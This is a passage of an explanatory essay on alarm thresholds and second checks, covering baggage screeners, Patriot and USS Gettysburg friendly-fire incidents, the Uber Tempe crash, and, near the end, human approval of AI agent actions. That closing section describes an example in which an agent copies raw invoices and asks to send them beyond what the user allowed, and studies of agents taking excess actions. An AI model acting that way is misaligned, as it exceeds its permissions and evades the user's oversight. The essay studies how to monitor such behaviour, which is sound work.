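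Sterchi and colleagues tested professional screeners with weapons from the airport's own training system and with new ones. The screeners found 79% of the familiar weapons and 58% of the new ones, and flagged 9% of harmless bags. The researchers then asked them to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Under this rule, an unfamiliar object is grounds for an alarm, as it is in an anomaly detector but not in a signature system. The hit rate rose to 90% for familiar weapons and 71% for new ones. False alarms rose to 25%, and the average time to clear a harmless bag rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds.

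These figures leave out ten of the 31 screeners, who barely changed their behaviour when asked. Half of the bags in the test contained a weapon, so the experiment doesn't show whether screeners could keep up the cautious rule through a shift in which they found nothing. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021) describes a related approach, in which novices learn to recognise harmless items rather than threats. This is attractive for unfamiliar threats because a trainer can collect examples of hair dryers and laptops but not of weapons nobody has thought of yet.

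### Attempts to reduce the prevalence effect

The prevalence effect has been hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help, and neither did splitting the image into two halves shown one after the other. Making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate the effect, and results for having two people search the same image are mixed. Asking people which object most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, did eliminate the effect, but this method picks out an object in every harmless bag. When another team added a second question, asking whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back.

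Of the seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in their 2007 experiments, only bursts of frequent targets helped. Volunteers searching for rare targets without feedback did a short block with common targets and feedback after each answer. Their hit rate on rare targets then improved, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they also became more likely to flag harmless bags. This would be expected if the burst had loosened their criterion for flagging bags.

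Becker and colleagues instead scattered the extra targets, or test images, through the task. In one experiment with 32 students, the test images raised the hit rate on the other, rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms did not increase significantly, but this is weak evidence against a looser criterion for reporting a target. If false alarms started at about 1%, a shift large enough to explain the extra hits would have raised them only to about 1.8%. The eye-tracking results are more convincing, and suggest that students learned from the test images where to look. They failed to look at the target in 12.5% of cases with test images and 17.8% without, while the share of targets they looked at and still missed did not change reliably.

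This is a problem for detecting unfamiliar threats. In another experiment, students searched for a T and an O at the same time, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the test images. The students improved more at finding a letter the more often it appeared, and they did not improve at all with a letter that never appeared.

Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was a test. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre on aviation security, this raises the share of bags with an apparent threat to about 2–4%. If real threats occur in one bag per million and test images in 3% of bags, a screener who follows the optimal-threshold formula and treats both alike would lower their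 criterion as much as if each miss had become about 31,000 times as bad.

Authorities introduced the system mainly to train screeners and measure their performance, and nobody seems to have shown that it helps them catch more real weapons at a working checkpoint. A trial would be difficult because real weapons are rare, but inspectors could compare the results of covert tests with and without the system. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) suggests only that the regular feedback might improve detection. The carry-over in the 2013 study is encouraging because it came from trained officers, but they were taking a test, not working at a checkpoint. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

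Feedback can make people even less willing to report rare threats. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. When threats are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing there. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect for screeners, who seldom learn what they have missed. Feedback that stresses misses can have the opposite effect. In a simulated mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers told participants they had missed more cancers than they really had, and the participants became too willing to report cancer.

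### Screeners who work with automatic detectors

Many airports use software to check X-ray images of bags for explosives. In most countries, a bag that triggers an alarm goes straight to a further search. Elsewhere, the software draws a red frame around the suspicious area and the screener decides whether the bag needs searching.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested the second arrangement with 122 airport screeners. They simulated a typical detector, a version with a stricter threshold, and a version that was active for only a quarter of the bags. CASRA's account gives these results.

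| Detector | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarm precision | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The typical and the stricter detector have almost the same d′, about 1.9, so the comparison shows how the threshold affects screeners. Screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right. With the typical detector, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which lack the wires and batteries of a complete bomb and can look like any lump of organic material. On these explosives, the screener and the detector together did worse than the detector would have done alone. CASRA calls this a cry-wolf effect.

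Screeners were good at recognising complete bombs and found 79–88% of them whichever detector they had, so the software added little. They were also right to dismiss many alarms, and they followed true alarms more often than false ones. Their final false-alarm rate with the typical detector was about the same as with the other two.

Precision would be even lower at a real checkpoint. The figures in the table imply that about 9% of the bags in the experiment contained explosives, but according to CASRA the share at checkpoints is 1–2%, nearly all of it test images and covert tests. At 1%, the typical detector's precision would be about 4% and the stricter one's about 11%. If screeners still matched their behaviour to the precision, they would dismiss nearly every alarm.

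Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions whenever precision is below 50%, and CASRA similarly advises sending every bag that triggers an alarm for a further search. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, had already suggested letting the detector decide. Either policy needs a detector with few false alarms. CASRA considers it feasible to search 5% of bags without extra staff, but not 20%. By 2021 some newer detectors flagged over 80% of explosives with false-alarm rates below 10%, which eased the trade-off between catching explosives and keeping the queue moving.

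Screeners still have to inspect the bags that the detector passes, because it misses some bombs that a person can see. But a good detector makes threats even rarer among those bags. If 1% of bags contain explosives and the typical detector flags 86% of those, about 0.18% of the bags it passes contain any. Players of the phone game found barely a quarter of the items that appeared at close to that frequency. The explosives that remain may also be unusual, since the detector has already flagged the familiar types.

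There is still little direct evidence on the prevalence effect in people assisted by AI. Caruso and colleagues list AI cues among the factors that shape the effect, but do not estimate how much difference the cues make. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of whether screeners concentrate less when software highlights guns and knives for them, and whether they do worse when it misses a weapon. CASRA had not yet analysed the data when it announced the study in June 2025.

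## What sentries and air defences assume about the unidentified

A baggage screener who is unsure about an object can have the bag opened, but a border sentry or an air defence crew may have a minute or less to decide about an unidentified arrival, and the response may kill. Commanders and designers therefore choose a default assumption about anyone or anything the monitor fails to identify. The monitor can treat arrivals as "hostile unless shown friendly" and respond to all that do not prove they are harmless, or as "harmless unless shown hostile" and let through all that show no clear sign of being a threat.

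A default assumption about unidentified arrivals works like an alarm threshold. Suppose each arrival gets a score for how hostile it looks, and one without identification scores somewhere in the middle. Assuming that unidentified arrivals are hostile puts the threshold below that middle score, which leads to false alarms about harmless strangers. If they are assumed friendly, the threshold is above it and some threats are missed. Similarly, on a network, anomaly detection flags unfamiliar activity, while signature detection lets it through.

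### Responses that nobody can undo

The choice of default depends heavily on what happens after an alarm. In the earlier worked example, where a miss was as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold was 2.15, and the monitor caught 44% of the familiar threats. That might be good enough if alarms lead to a search. If an alarm instead fires a gun, and killing a harmless person is as bad as letting a threat through, the best threshold rises to 4.45 and the monitor catches only 0.7% of those threats. It is far too inaccurate to control the gun, though it can still show a guard where to look.

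Waiting is also more valuable when the response is irreversible. Sentries can end a search or lift a barrier when new evidence arrives, but they can't undo a fatal shot. Holding fire isn't always better, because the harm from a missile that gets through is also irreversible. A crew has to weigh what it could learn in the next few seconds against the chance that the threat arrives first.

### Robotic sentries in Korea

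South Korean companies have built armed sentry robots for places where almost nobody is supposed to be. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, an entry in a weapons database, describes Samsung's SGR-A1, a fixed gun developed for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Its heat and motion sensors detect people and alert a command centre. According to the entry, the robot classifies anyone entering the zone as an enemy by default, then tries to identify the person by voice recognition and an access code.

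The last step is the decision to use a weapon. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* quotes sales literature that calls the system remote-controlled, which implies that a person makes this decision. The weapon options include a machine gun with real or rubber bullets and an acoustic device that makes intruders nauseous. This product description does not show which weapons the army installed, or whether it ever let the robot fire without an operator.

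*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses another Korean turret, DODAAM's Super aEgis II, as an example of a robotic sentry weapon. The turret finds and tracks a person and can broadcast a spoken warning. Its original version could reportedly fire automatically, but customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. An operator then had to enter a password to unlock the gun and give a separate command to shoot. If so, the buyers wanted the turret to watch and aim, but they wanted a human to decide whether to shoot instead of relying on the turret's default assumption.

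An access code shows whether a person has permission to be there, not whether the person is dangerous. A defector, a lost villager and an infiltrator would all fail the sentry's challenge, as would a soldier who had forgotten the code or could not hear the sentry ask for it.

Suppose 1,000 people approach a guarded gate, of whom 970 have a code, 25 are harmless strangers without one, and 5 are intruders. If 2% of the code holders fail the challenge, about 49 people fail in total, and only 5 of them are intruders. Perfectly reliable codes would prevent the 19 failures by code holders, but 25 of the 30 people who still failed would be harmless.

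Codes therefore help when the guards can issue them in advance to nearly everyone who has a good reason to come. They help little with unfamiliar arrivals, because a system that checks only for a code can't tell a harmless stranger from a hostile one. Codes can also create misses, since an intruder with a stolen code passes as a friend.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Military aircraft carry an electronic version of the access code, called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station, ship or another aircraft transmits a signal, and the aircraft's equipment replies automatically. Some replies are encrypted so that an enemy can't easily imitate them. Despite the name, the system can identify only friends. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence could come from an enemy, a civilian without the right equipment, or a friend whose equipment has failed.

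If hostile aircraft and missiles never reply, and a share s of friendly aircraft fail to reply, silence multiplies the odds that an arrival is hostile by a likelihood ratio of 1/s. The resulting odds also depend on how common hostile arrivals are. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while American-made Patriot missile batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1, which the table uses as the starting odds.

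| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Chance that a silent arrival is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 71% |

If shooting down a friend is as bad as missing an enemy, a crew should fire only when the arrival is more than 50% likely to be hostile. With a failure rate of 1 in 100, the speed, course and other evidence would have to favour a hostile arrival by another 40 to 1 to justify firing. The board did not publish a failure rate, but it concluded that the encrypted system, Mode 4, had performed very poorly in Iraq. Many training exercises had already shown the same weakness.

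### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. Its criteria included flight profile, the absence of an IFF reply and other characteristics. They were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

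The crew had about a minute to decide and little to check. The display showed a missile heading straight for them, and the aircraft did not reply to the IFF signal. The lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria, so treating it as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. The battery's IFF Mode 4 equipment worked, but the battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1, a simpler system that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

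The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The crew did not know their IFF was broken, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without it.

The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

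The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. This would have protected the Tornado, and the inquiry's view is reasonable when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles. But tighter criteria would also make the system more likely to miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

Other changes were meant to make friendly aircraft less likely to fail to answer an IFF challenge. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF with a control authority after take-off, and modifying the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure set off a cockpit warning. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would also fit newer IFF equipment to all its Tornados of that type.

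Patriot operators also have to choose what happens by default when they do nothing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that a battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades and later led the army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance. He writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. A battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which gave people time for a second look.

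In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A battalion officer ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

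The official summary is different. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the US Central Command's conclusion that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered the launch. The summary did not explain how an aircraft could look like a much faster missile. Hawley offers an explanation, but he wrote it more than a decade later in what he calls a mostly personal story, so the cause remains uncertain.

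Both accounts describe safeguards that gave less protection than people expected. Standby required a person to act before the battery could fire, but the order that removed this protection sounded like routine preparation. Agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software and shared their results.

Patriot did very well by the measures used for other monitors. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, which gives an alarm precision of 82%, a figure many network security teams would welcome. Those two mistakes occurred over about 41,000 sorties. But up to 62 batteries were observing those flights, so the Defense Science Board estimated millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths. The board concluded that a largely automatic system designed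 for heavy missile attacks did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

After the second loss, the US Air Force, which had operational control over the batteries, reversed the default, and according to Hawley, Patriot crews could no longer fire even in self-defence without specific authorisation. He points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get it, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq launched no more missiles for Patriot to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the stricter rule would have allowed. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The army also changed its training, and crews now practise similar incidents and learn to question the computer's classifications.

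### USS Gettysburg

More than twenty years later, the crew of a US Navy cruiser made a similar mistake. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Houthi forces in the Red Sea, USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

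The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over and didn't know about the fault, so the jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarises the Navy's investigation, reports that people on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions between ships and jets, had also been down for about three hours that evening, but it came back more than two hours before the shooting.

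The fault made a missing reply useless as evidence. If the IFF works and 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 100. If the ship can't receive or display replies, friendly and hostile aircraft look the same. The crew also started with the wrong odds. People who are under attack and believe that their own aircraft have all landed tend to treat an unknown contact as hostile even without a written rule.

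A monitor that relies on missing replies needs to show operators whether its receiver is working. One simple test is whether the monitor still identifies aircraft known to be friendly. A sudden rise in unknown contacts is also a warning, because a broken receiver could cause it as easily as an attack could.

The captain had other evidence, and the investigation found that his decision to fire was wrong given all of it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the official causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group, but does not mention the IFF. Breaking Defense reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, much as Hawley had criticised the army's trust in Patriot.

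The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, leaving very little time to correct the mistake. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but according to Air Force Times the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in its ships' combat software and started 15 training initiatives. These repairs should make unknown contacts rarer, but crews will still have to decide how to respond to those that remain.

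### The Uber test car in Tempe

The opposite default contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Unlike the object detectors that ignored unfamiliar objects entirely, this system tracked her, but it never identified her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the system's changing classifications of her.

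| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
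| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software treated an unknown object as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. This default is sensible for a traffic cone or a roadside bin. But each time the software changed its classification of a woman walking towards the car's lane back to "unknown", it stopped predicting that she would move.

Every change of classification also made the software discard her previous positions, so despite having several seconds of measurements of an object crossing the road, it kept treating the object as if it had just appeared. The software's default predictions did not include pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with her. The situation was not new to Uber, whose cars had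 driven the route about 50,000 times and whose operators had occasionally met people crossing there.

When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable, because other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of the 37 earlier incidents, although the NTSB did not link these to false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not just make it less severe.

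The delay in braking mattered less than the software's default. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. It was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, so braking then would have prevented the collision without an extreme manoeuvre.

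The repeated changes of classification were a sign that the software could not identify what was in front of the car. If the car had slowed down and the object had turned out to be harmless, the car could have sped up again after losing a few seconds. Uber set a high threshold for a drastic response, as one should when false alarms are dangerous, but made too little use of the mild, reversible response available earlier.

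Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to catch what the software missed. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight of its operators. The system didn't alert her when the one-second delay began, so she had to notice the danger herself in order to take over. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

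After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. In Uber's test on the recorded sensor data, the new software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

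Uber told investigators that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but the new tests took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. They don't show how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at the 45 mph allowed in Tempe.

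## Passing uncertain cases to a second check

Slowing down for an object that might be a person is a middle option between a drastic response and none. Escalating uncertain cases is another. A monitor with two thresholds can pass inputs that score low, block those that score high, and escalate the rest to a person, a slower program or a further test.

### Where a second check pays

Engineers call this the reject option, because the classifier can reject an input instead of assigning it to a class. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) gave the best rule for using it. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and t for a rejection, the classifier should reject an input whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds t. With t at 0.2, it answers only when its best guess is at least 80% likely to be right.

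Chow also showed that the error rate follows from how often the classifier rejects inputs at each setting. Suppose an operator raises t from 0.10 to 0.12, and the classifier then answers another 5% of all inputs. Each of those answers has a 10–12% chance of being wrong, so the error rate rises by about half a percentage point. The operator can calculate this without knowing any of the right answers, as long as the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

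Doctors have a harder version of the problem, because their errors differ in severity and the extra test can be wrong or do harm. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two.

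The same reasoning works for a monitor. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 100 and a review 0.2, and let q be the probability that an input is a threat. The expected loss is 100q for passing the input and 1 − q for blocking it. If the reviewer is never wrong, the loss from review is 0.2 whatever q is, so review is better than passing when q is above 0.002 and better than blocking when q is below 0.8.

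If a reviewer misses a share m of threats but never flags a harmless input, the misses add 100 × m × q to the expected loss. Review is then worthwhile only when q is between 0.2 / (100 × (1 − m)) and 0.8 / (1 + 100 × m).

| Reviewer | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Never wrong | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Misses 20% of threats | 0.0025 | 0.038 |
| Misses 80% of threats | 0.0099 (review never pays) | 0.0099 |

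When the reviewer misses 20% of threats, the lower limit hardly moves, but the upper one falls sharply. For example, an input with a 5% chance of being a threat still has a 1.04% chance after this reviewer clears it. That is just above the single threshold of 0.99%, so the operator should block the input whatever the reviewer decides. The US National Academies describe the same principle in medicine, where a test is useful only if its result can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In their example, the probability is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, and many doctors would not order the test.

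A good reviewer can make review very valuable. In the earlier worked example, a million inputs included 1,000 familiar threats, and the best single threshold caught 44% of them. With a perfect reviewer at these costs, the monitor would escalate every input scoring above about 1.35 and catch 74% of the familiar threats. Total losses, including the cost of the reviews, would fall from about 72,000 to 44,000. The share of unfamiliar threats caught would rise from 5% to 20%, if the reviewer could recognise them. But this would take about 90,000 reviews, far more than most alarm budgets allow.

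### When the probability itself is wrong

Everything so far depends on q. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the classifier's probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This can help when a classifier is consistently overconfident about one class. It helps less with an input from a new category, because the classifier may give it a wrong label with high confidence, which keeps it out of the doubtful range.

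*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a second check for AI agents, which act through tools such as programs that send email or delete files. A language model reads each tool's description and works out what the tool can do, so that a user's rule such as "never delete" applies to it. If the model's confidence is below 0.6, the system asks the user. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below that threshold, and the model made most of its dangerous mistakes with higher confidence. In simulated bans, asking the user reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of other tools needlessly stopped or queried from 4% to 7%.

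A monitor can therefore combine two grounds for escalation, a doubtful probability and a high novelty score. Let n be the probability that an input is unfamiliar, q its threat probability if it is familiar, and w the share of unfamiliar inputs that are threats. The overall threat probability is

(1 − n) × q + n × w.

Suppose q is only 0.0005, low enough on its own to let the input pass. If n is 10%, a perfect reviewer is still worth consulting once w exceeds about 1.6%.

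Nobody knows w, but a rough estimate is enough with a good reviewer. If an input is certainly unfamiliar, a perfect reviewer is worth consulting for any w from 0.2% to 80%. The estimate matters much more with a worse reviewer, so sending every unfamiliar input to a person is a sound policy only if that person is good at judging such inputs. Professional baggage screeners missed 42% of the new weapons in the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, and at that miss rate review is worthwhile only if w is between about 0.3% and 1.9%.

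Missing evidence can be a separate reason for caution. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor for AI agents that returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when its record of where a file's contents came from is incomplete. In the strict setting, the system blocked both violations and unknowns. For one agent, this reduced unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% with little disruption to harmless work.

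### From an automatic alarm to an opened bag

US airports check hold luggage in up to three steps. A CT scanner examines every bag in about three seconds. If it raises an alarm, an officer spends about 20 seconds looking at the image. Bags that the officer can't clear go to a room where staff test them for traces of explosives or open them, which takes about four minutes.

In *Capability Gaps and Secondary Screening*, Merzbacher (2015) estimated the yearly load with a cost model based on one manufacturer's alarm rates. Scanners raised alarms on 15–35% of bags, and Merzbacher assumed that officers cleared half of those on screen.

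| Step | Bags a year |
|---|---|
| CT scanner | 400 million |
| Officer views the image | About 100 million |
| Trace test or hand search | About 58 million |

The last step alone took more than 2,500 person-years of labour every year. A more recent result, from one US airport in 2026, is much better. Nearly 95% of checked bags there needed no further screening, and staff had to touch fewer than 1% (Airport Improvement, 2026), so officers must be clearing about four in five alarms from the image. This airport may not be typical.

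About 8 million of the 58 million bags skipped the image check because of "shield" alarms. According to a committee of the US National Academies that studied the scanners in 2008 and 2009, some bags skip the check because X-rays can't penetrate an object inside or the bag lay badly in the machine, which leaves no usable image to review. The same design is sensible for unfamiliar inputs in general. If a case is doubtful because the evidence is unreadable, it should go straight to a different kind of test, since showing the same evidence to a second reader wastes time.

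These figures measure workload, not how many bombs the chain would catch. The committee could not find hard system-wide data even on the causes of false alarms. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) illustrates a chain with invented numbers. A cheap cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 are threats, and flags 90 threats and 500 harmless items. An expensive scanner then examines only those 590 and flags 88 threats and 20 harmless items. Alarm precision rises from 15% to 81%, largely because threats make up 1% of the items reaching the cheap scanner and 15% of those reaching the expensive one. However, the expensive scanner misses two threats that the cheap one flagged, and no later check in the chain can catch the ten that the cheap scanner passed.

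Improving one step can also make the whole chain of checks worse. In Merzbacher's example, a scanner gains the ability to detect homemade explosives and starts to raise alarms on toiletries. The later steps may be poorly suited to resolving these alarms, and may receive more of them than they can handle. Detecting a new kind of threat doesn't help if the next person in the chain dismisses the alarm.

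### How people respond to alarms that are usually false

People do dismiss alarms, as the airport screeners tested by Hügli and colleagues did. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, describes a 1995 experiment by Getty, Swets and others in which people responded less often and more slowly when fewer of the alarms were real. It also cites work suggesting that operators comply more if someone tells them in advance what share of the alarms will be real, since they then expect some false alarms and don't conclude that the system is broken.

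Some operators turn the alarm off, and Cazares collects three such cases from newspapers. In 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked a warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Someone had switched off the radar system's audible alarm because its beeping bothered him, and the operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared. In the same year an Amtrak train crashed near Baltimore with tape wrapped around the warning whistle in its cab. At Los Angeles airport in 2006, controllers silenced a runway alert after a false alarm, and two days later two aircraft nearly collided. Newspapers covered these cases because something went wrong, so they don't show how often people disable alarms or how often doing so matters.

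A graded alarm is meant to keep people's attention by showing how strong the evidence is. In the worked example, a threshold of 2.15 produces about 16,000 alarms per million inputs, and fewer than 3% are real. If alarms above 3.5 are shown in red and the rest in amber, about 300 are red. Of these, 22% are real, compared with 2.3% of the amber ones. But the red alarms include only 7% of the familiar threats and about 0.1% of the unfamiliar ones. When a new kind of threat does set off an alarm, it will almost always be an amber one, which operators learn to ignore.

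Another option is to let users adjust the threshold. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students inspect simulated products using a warning light whose threshold they could reset after every ten items. The researchers varied how common faults were and whether the penalty for a miss was 2.4 times that for a false alarm or the reverse. Swapping the penalties moved the best threshold by 1.7 on a logarithmic scale of the likelihood ratio, but the students moved theirs by less than 0.5.

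Some students saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each setting they considered. Others saw how likely a product was to be faulty if the light was red, and intact if it was green. Only the second group came close to the best adjustment for the frequency of faults, and even they largely ignored the costs. Users therefore need help with thresholds, but the display that helped most requires the threat's base rate and hit rate, so a designer can't produce it for an unfamiliar threat.

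### People who approve the actions of AI agents

Many AI agents ask permission before they run a command or send a file, which makes the user the second check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A stronger hint is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

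Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the prevalence effect in baggage screening, though fatigue could also cause it. With the costs in the table above, a reviewer who misses 86% of threats is not worth consulting at any probability.

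Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison has three weaknesses: the testers had no project of their own to lose, Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. If the testers refused harmless requests about 3% of the time, as ordinary users do for requests in general, their d′ was about 0.8. That would mean they were poor at recognising danger as well as reluctant to refuse.

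Part of the trouble is that a request may not include the information needed to judge it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem isn't visible in the request. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

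| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

d′ rises from about 1.3 in the top row to 1.8 in the bottom row, so the volunteers became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, not merely stricter. Most of the gain came from having the facts at all, and the difference between the log and the rearranged version could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the study doesn't show whether people would still spend 33 seconds reading about a request after seeing a hundred harmless ones.

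Yan's experiment casts doubt on asking less often as a remedy. In it, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decided what to ask about | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the agent asked about everything) | 18.0 | 59.6% |
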